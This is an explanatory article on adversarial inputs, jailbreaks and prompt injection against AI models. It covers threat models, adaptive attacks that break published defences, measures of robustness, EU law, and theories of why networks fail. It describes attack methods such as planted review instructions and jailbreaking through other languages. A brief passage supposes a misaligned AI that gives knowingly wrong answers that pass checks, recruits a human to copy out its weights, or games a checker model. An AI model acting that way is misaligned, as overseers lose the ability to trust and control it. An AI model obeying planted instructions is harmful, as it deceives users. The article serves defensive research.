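# Making AI models robust by default against adversarial inputs and misuse

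## What are adversarial inputs and jailbreaks?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model fail. It might be a photograph whose pixels an attacker has altered so slightly that nobody would notice, or a chat message worded to get past the rules that a developer has trained into a chatbot. Researchers call a model robust if it behaves as intended even on such inputs. It is robust by default if it does so without help from filters or other protection around it.

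The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attacks that draw harmful outputs from AI models have become harder to carry out, but users can still sometimes obtain such outputs.

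### From input to output

Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. They pass through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight, which multiplies any value passing along it. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many labelled examples and, when the answer is wrong, adjusting the weights a little so that the right label would score higher. Early layers usually end up detecting edges and simple shapes, which later layers combine into faces or objects, though no programmer chose these features.

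A language model does the same with text. Its input is a string of word fragments called tokens, and its output is a score for every token that might come next. Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers that people have written, then reward the kinds of output that human raters prefer and penalise the kinds they dislike.

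Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for severe risks. It lists refusal training among the defences against misuse and adds that the model must also resist jailbreaks. Removing a dangerous ability altogether would be ideal, but the paper describes this as technically elusive so far. After refusal training, a model therefore usually still has the ability but tends to decline requests to use it.

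OpenAI has since changed the form of this training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the older method as drawing a brittle yes-or-no boundary based on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used a reward that falls in proportion to how harmful the answer is and rises with the amount of safe help it contains. The model's restraint still lies in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and an attacker can still look for inputs on which that restraint fails.

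*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface and content filters. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The distinction matters for any claim about robustness because a filter can catch a bad answer that the model has already produced.

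### The 2013 discovery

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Image classifiers had recently become very good, and people took it for granted that a tiny change to a picture would not alter a good classifier's answer, since it does not alter what the picture shows. Szegedy and colleagues went looking for exceptions. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network f assign that label:

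minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the ordinary length of the change, treated as a list of numbers. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. The procedure is like training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, and does so to make a wrong answer more likely instead of the right one.

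"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that this worked on every network and every image tested. In one test, the researchers altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled each one "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the pictures looked the same as before. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

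Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this type back to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004, and they credit a second group, Biggio and colleagues, with independently finding a similar method in 2013. The result was awkward because it affected the same networks whose accuracy had impressed everyone. Researchers are still working out why the weakness exists, in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

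An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, someone could change the pixels of a daisy photograph by amounts too small to see and cause a plant identification app to report a cactus. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks give such wrong answers with high confidence.

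The attacker here is whoever controls the image, either a user or a third party. At the face-recognition service ID.me, the attackers were users who held up masks or other people's photographs. The service logged more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign to mislead a passing car's camera is a third party.

### Average case and worst case

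Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise, and the results show why adversarial robustness is a subject of its own. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images and erred on only 1.64% of new ones. When they altered the training images with changes chosen to make that network fail, averaging 0.058 per pixel, its accuracy on them fell to 0%. Larger changes made by random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly legible, the network got 51% right in their demonstration.

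Ordinary testing measures average-case performance by drawing inputs at random and counting the failures. For a classifier, this gives the clean accuracy, the probability that f(x) equals the true label y for a randomly drawn image x. Worst-case performance counts an image as a success only if f(x + r) = y for *every* change r up to some permitted size. Researchers usually can't check every change, so they run an attack and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly, which they call robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because the attack may miss changes that cause errors.

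The same gap between average and worst-case robustness appears across different kinds of attack. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading image models against several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points. The exact size deserves some caution because it comes from one independent researcher, but one would expect a gap in this direction because an attacker can pick the kind of change that a model handles worst.

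Repeated attempts can defeat a chatbot that rarely fails. Suppose a model correctly refuses 999 times in 1,000. If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and 5,000 tries raise the chance above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and can reuse and share a wording that works.

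### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

An attacker rarely needs to hide anything from view when targeting a language model, because a chat message can contain any text. Altering a picture of a daisy to fool an image model, by contrast, is pointless if the picture no longer looks like a daisy.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a publisher offers a chatbot for discussing detective novels and has trained it never to name the murderer. A reader asks for the name, is refused, and tries other wordings for half an hour until one gets the chatbot to reveal it. Developers worry about jailbreaks that get a model to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker with many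 questions.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise online reviews of local bakeries. One baker has added a note to a review, telling any AI that reads it to rank that bakery first. If the assistant obeys, the user gets a biased summary despite having done nothing unusual. The harm can be greater when the model is an agent, meaning a system that can act through tools, because planted text might cause it to forward private emails or delete files.

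Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Both arrive as one stream of text, and nothing in its form distinguishes the user's request, which the model should follow, from a review it should only read. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form meant for names and addresses.

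Usage of "prompt injection" varies. The NIST taxonomy uses it both for attacks by users who override an application's built-in instructions and for third-party attacks, which it calls "indirect prompt injection". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "prompt injection" for third-party attacks. This usage is more convenient because it distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks, which come from the user.

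### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Without one, the claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning. In the 2013 experiments, the attacker knew every weight and could alter any pixel, though only slightly. A person trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot sees only its replies but can type anything, and may lose their account for trying.

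In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. The attacker can use the weights to calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, has this knowledge. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores or just its final answer. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

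Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial inputs, and try those inputs on the real target. The 2013 digit experiments showed this effect on a small scale. Examples made against one network caused a slightly smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused it no errors.

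An attacker's resources include computing power, queries, money and human effort. Nasr and colleagues estimate that one well-known automated attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries, to craft a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation at all. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, for which the criminals had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

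A threat model should also specify whether the attacker may adapt to the defence. A static attack is written without reference to the defence being tested, and researchers often take such attacks from a published list. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat that particular defence. Which type is used can determine whether a defence appears to work. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that work by drawing a model's attention back to the user's own request. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had a success rate as low as 1%, measured as the share of test cases in which the planted instructions worked. With an adaptive search, the rate exceeded 95% for both defences.

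They did the same to ten other defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the 12 had success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power because it followed the custom in cryptography of assuming a capable opponent who knows the design. The experiment therefore shows that the defences can be broken, but provides much less evidence about how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

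### Errors and bad goals

Models also fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. Shah and colleagues classify risks by who the adversary is, if there is one. In misuse, the adversary is the user. A mistake has no adversary, as in their example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checks.

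The same wrong output can be a mistake or an adversarial failure, depending on how the input came about, and the remedies differ. Testing on realistic cases and fixing what goes wrong prevents many mistakes, and Shah and colleagues expect this to work about as well for AI as it does for people. It gives much weaker assurance against an attacker, who looks for cases the tests left out. Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy.

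A jailbroken model need not have bad goals of its own, because a person has steered it. Prompt injection fits Shah and colleagues' scheme less neatly, since they define misuse by the user's intent and the user here is innocent. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's control. If one model checks another's work, a misaligned model could also become the attacker itself, searching for outputs that the checker wrongly approves.

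## What would a model have to do to be robust by default?

"Robust by default" resembles "secure by default", a term from software security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad use that term for products that are "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* of their joint guidance, updated in October 2023, compares such protection to the seatbelts in every new car and applies the agencies' principles to AI models. The agencies expect well-designed products to still have vulnerabilities, but attacks on them should take more resources, and customers should not have to do the protecting themselves.

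### The model or the product

The definition of "secure by default" specifies who has to do the work, but not where in the product the protection sits. A chatbot company could meet it by switching on good filters for every customer, even if the model behind the filters were easy to jailbreak. "Robust by default" can therefore mean either system-level robustness, which is a property of the whole product as the developer ships it, or model-level robustness, which is a property of the model's weights.

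The shipped product also varies with how people access the model. Someone using the developer's own app gets the model with all the safeguards around it. A programmer who reaches the same model through an API, an interface for other software, may get fewer safeguards, and someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the weights. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The difference came from safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt.

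Outsiders often cannot tell whether robustness comes from the model itself or from safeguards around it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attacks that researchers developed on open models in 2023 and then used successfully on commercial ones. Some of the commercial models soon resisted those attacks, but it remained unclear whether their developers had improved the models or just blocked the known attacks. The difference may not matter to a user of the finished product, but it matters once the model is built into another company's product or run on someone else's computer, because only the protection within the model is sure to go with it.

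### Worst-case loss

For image classifiers, the standard definition of robustness comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training tries to make a network's average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input before the network sees it:

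ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and S for the set of permitted changes. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises the loss the most on one image, and E averages the resulting loss over images drawn at random. An attacker searches for the worst δ, while someone training a robust network looks for weights θ that make ρ small.

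If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to the image can make the network misclassify it, even a change found by an attack that nobody has invented yet. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If this loss stays below about 0.69 under the worst permitted change, the correct label's probability stays above one half under every permitted change, so the network classifies the image correctly.

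Finding the exact worst case is usually intractable, so researchers bound it from both sides. An attack gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the network, gives an upper bound. Schwinn and colleagues note that the gap between the two is often large.

All of this depends on S, which is easy to write down for pixels. A common choice lets every pixel's brightness change by at most a fixed amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel at 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The picture still shows the same thing, so the correct label stays the same, and a computer can instantly check whether an attacker kept to the rule. But classifiers that withstand these small changes can still fail on shifted colours, bad weather or a printed patch, which the rule doesn't cover. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for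 broader measures of visual similarity.

Text has no equally good rule. Counting the words an attacker changes is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Since a jailbreaker can send any text, the natural choice of S is everything a user could type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that set includes 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 20 tokens.

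The loss is also hard to define. An image label is right or wrong, but a chatbot can give a harmful-sounding answer that is useless, or a polite refusal followed by real help, and human raters may disagree about what is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that researchers first work on simpler problems where success is unambiguous. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden trigger, then measure how well an attack finds the trigger. Schwinn and colleagues concede that progress on such problems may not carry over to real misuse. People have jailbroken leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found.

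### The requirements

A testable claim of robustness must describe the attacker, including their budget. For example, the claim might be that a team of five experts who know the design, with three months and $50,000 to spend on queries, will not find a universal jailbreak. The attackers must also be free to adapt to the defence. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences, mostly from the era of image classifiers, that adaptive attacks later broke. With image classifiers, researchers could spot a faulty test by checking whether attackers did better with more computing power, but they warn that such checks are difficult to apply to chatbots. In early 2025, they also reported that people were still better than automated methods at jailbreaking language models, so the budget should include human hours as well as computing time.

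A model that refused every request would pass any such test, so a claim of robustness must also account for false positives. Anthropic reported that, in its cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Even a low rate of false positives can matter a lot because most users are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one it could catch.

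The model should also lose little of its ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how a heavily safeguarded product performed when outside testers ran ordinary benchmarks on it. Claude Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in one index, mostly science questions, and refused nearly 100% of another tester's biology and cybersecurity questions. Robustness can also require a larger model. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images correctly.

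A robust model has to resist attacks through every input channel and in every language it understands. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With the safeguards, that chance fell to 57.1%.

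Robustness should be judged by a model's lowest score, because an average hides this kind of weakness. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attacks in 19 languages and 50% in a twentieth. Its average is above 97%, but an attacker with translation software will use the twentieth language.

Model-level robustness should also survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Customers fine-tune models for innocent reasons, but anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the attacker can change the model itself.

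### How much failure is acceptable?

The strictest standard allows no failures, which corresponds to a worst-case loss near zero. It is attractive because nobody has to guess how skilled or well funded the attackers are. But it requires certificates, and according to Schwinn and colleagues, most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or add a great deal of computation. The size of language models adds to the difficulty. A certificate also covers only the changes in S, so it is of limited use where nobody can say what S should be.

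Most computer security settles for making attacks impractical. Even modern cryptography usually guarantees only that breaking a code would take an infeasible amount of computation. Mądry and colleagues draw on this precedent when they limit their attacker to methods that follow the network's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the loss. Testers can also measure the difficulty of an attack in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average, so an attacker who pays $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time would spend an average of $100.

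Any estimate of what it costs to jailbreak a model needs careful interpretation. Once one person has paid to find a universal jailbreak, they can post it for everyone else to use for free. An amount that deters a casual attacker will not deter a government, and the cost falls over time as tools improve.

A third option is to tolerate failures that do not lead to catastrophe, the standard in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. This standard is more lenient about most errors, but applying it requires predicting their consequences. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it meets the standard, because the consequences depend on what the model is connected to. A prompt injection that spoils a restaurant recommendation might do serious damage if the same model controlled laboratory equipment.

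For a small image classifier with a clear S, zero failures is at least a meaningful goal. For a language model, the most workable approach seems to be to use the catastrophe standard to pick out the failures that matter most, such as help with biological weapons, and then measure how hard it is for an attacker to cause them.

### Counting attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

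1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent probability p = 1% of succeeding, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. For any small p, the chance is about 63% after 1/p attempts. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would need to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

Confirming such a low failure rate takes many tests. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence. For large n, this is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A model that withstands all 300 attempts in a test could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would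 get through more often than not. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample, the same calculation shows that attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all possible scenarios. The calculation gives no limit for new kinds of attack, and 300 rewordings of one idea provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

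Real attempts also don't follow the formula for repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these results with what we would expect from the first attempt if tries were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
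| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average over all requests rose far more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

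Suppose, for example, that half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests and about 1% of the hard ones will have succeeded, for a total near 50%. Putting the average success rate for one attempt, about 5%, into the formula would instead predict 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the slow, power-law rise they observed appears when enough requests have very low success rates. For one small model, Llama 3 8B, no requests had such low rates, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

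When attackers learn from each refusal, their attempts are not independent and later ones are more likely to succeed, so the formula underestimates the risk. The formula is most reliable when someone repeats a fixed attack on a single request, with fresh randomness each time.

### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

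The EU AI Act uses the word "robustness" differently from most researchers in this field. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ naturally from the training data. In Article 15 of the Act, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The next paragraph treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, and calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". This wording fits prompt injection well, but it is less clear whether it also covers a jailbreak by an authorised user.

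These duties apply to whole systems, so a provider could meet them partly by putting filters around a weak model. They also apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

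## Why do trained networks fail on inputs chosen to break them?

Ordinary training optimizes only average performance, so we should expect some inputs to fool a trained network. It is more surprising that such inputs lie so close to almost every normal image and often fool other networks too. Researchers have offered several explanations, which conflict less than they seem to from the titles of their papers.

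### Many small changes add up

Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity, meaning that a network's output might bend sharply between one input and the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the real cause was nearly the opposite. A linear model computes its score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. When the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by

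ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01 that all push the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 1.0, although each change contributes only 0.001. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. This fits the 2013 finding that networks tolerate far more random noise than noise chosen to break them.

Neural networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this was enough to make networks vulnerable. Their attack calculated once how the loss depended on each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss. A single step like this would often fail if the loss curved sharply. With an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised a digit-recognition network's error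 rate from about 1% to 89.4%, though people could still read the altered digits easily.

The linear account doesn't explain why training spreads weight over so many inputs. The shift in a model's output depends on the combined size of all the weights, so if a model put a weight of 1 on one input and ignored the other 999, its output would shift by only 0.01.

### Patterns that people do not see

One answer is that many faint patterns in images do predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. The paper calls useful features that fail this test non-robust.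 Training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely on a texture invisible to people as readily as on ears or a tail if both predict the label equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They took each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for it.
2. They altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class.
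3. They relabelled the image to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new network learned something useful from the adversarial changes, which it should not have done if they were meaningless quirks of the first network. When the new labels were random, it classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that relied on what people can see in those images would have done worse than guessing, but the new network still got 43.7% right. This second result is stronger evidence that the changes carry useful information, because slight traces of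 visible features could have helped with random labels but not with consistently wrong ones.

Non-robust features may also explain why attacks transfer, since networks that learn from similar images should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

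In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that non-robust features carry much real information. They trained networks by several methods on images containing mainly non-robust features, then measured what share of the accuracy from normal images each method kept. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training with labels kept 64.5%. Contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, kept only 7.4%. With images built from robust features, ordinary training kept 88.0% and contrastive learning 77.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method.

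This narrows the original claim without refuting it, because the claim was about classifiers that learn from labels, and the features do work for those. Li and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues filtered a dataset to keep only robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found that this robustness was limited under a stronger set of attacks, so cleaning the data may not be enough. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes, and note that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features.

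### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

If non-robust features are useful, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this happens in a simple invented task. The label is either +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

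With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature points to the correct label only about 51% of the time, but their average does so more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore use the average. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift every feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

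δ × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Reversing the weak features makes an input look exactly like an unattacked member of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. An accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in such cases. These cases make up 5% of unattacked inputs but 95% of attacked ones, which is where the factor of 19 comes from. More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

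*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* drew an objection within months from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which argues that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. An adversarial example is supposed to keep its true label, but here the attacker gives the input the features expected of the other class.

Real images may also be unlike the invented task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart classes are in four standard datasets, defining the distance between two images as their largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks in robustness experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031. An altered image therefore stays within 0.031 of its own class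 and at least 0.181 from any other. The other datasets were similar, apart from a handful of noisy or duplicate images. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Building that classifier would require knowing every possible image of each class, so the proof does not show how to train one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but that nothing guarantees training will find it. Tsipras and colleagues also accept that classifiers that are both accurate and robust may exist for real benchmarks. On this evidence, the conflict between accuracy and robustness probably comes from how networks now learn and not from the images themselves, although current methods for making image models robust do reduce accuracy.

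### Crowded representations

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces. A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles. A network can store more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition, but reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others.

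This overlap does little harm on normal inputs, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the reading for the target rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with internal features in place of pixels.

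In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, meaning training on attacks generated against the model as it learns, had the opposite effect, leaving fewer features per unit.

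They could not control superposition in a full-size image classifier, so they measured it indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder worked better on robust versions of the classifier, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Other measurements conflict with this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features by another method and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

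Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test so far in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small classifiers and varied the number of dimensions available for a given number of classes. With one dimension per class, the directions did not overlap and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the changes predicted from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks' features were arranged differently, and 98% of the time when patterns in the training data had produced the same arrangement.

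So superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. But the result with no overlap may not carry over to photographs, because every input number in this task was genuine evidence for some class, which left no non-robust features for an attacker to use.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer near the end of networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They used the overlaps between classes in that layer to predict how each attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but at only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues point out that the networks' robustness stayed low at every width. If overlap in that layer were the main cause of their vulnerability, widening it should have helped. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure,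 could still be important. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is a sufficient cause, not a necessary one.

### Why refusals fail

These accounts explain why small changes can fool a network, but they don't explain why jailbreaks work. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) starts from two causes that Wei and colleagues identified in 2023. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to be helpful and coherent as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these objectives against each other. For example, a chatbot that refuses to name the murderer in a detective novel might still reveal the name when a reader asks for a complete summary of the last chapter.

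The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers only some of what the model can do. Pre-training includes text in many languages and styles, but refusal training includes far fewer. If the publisher trained its chatbot only in English to keep the secret, the chatbot might reveal it in Icelandic. Broader safety training should help with this, but would not by itself remove a conflict between objectives.

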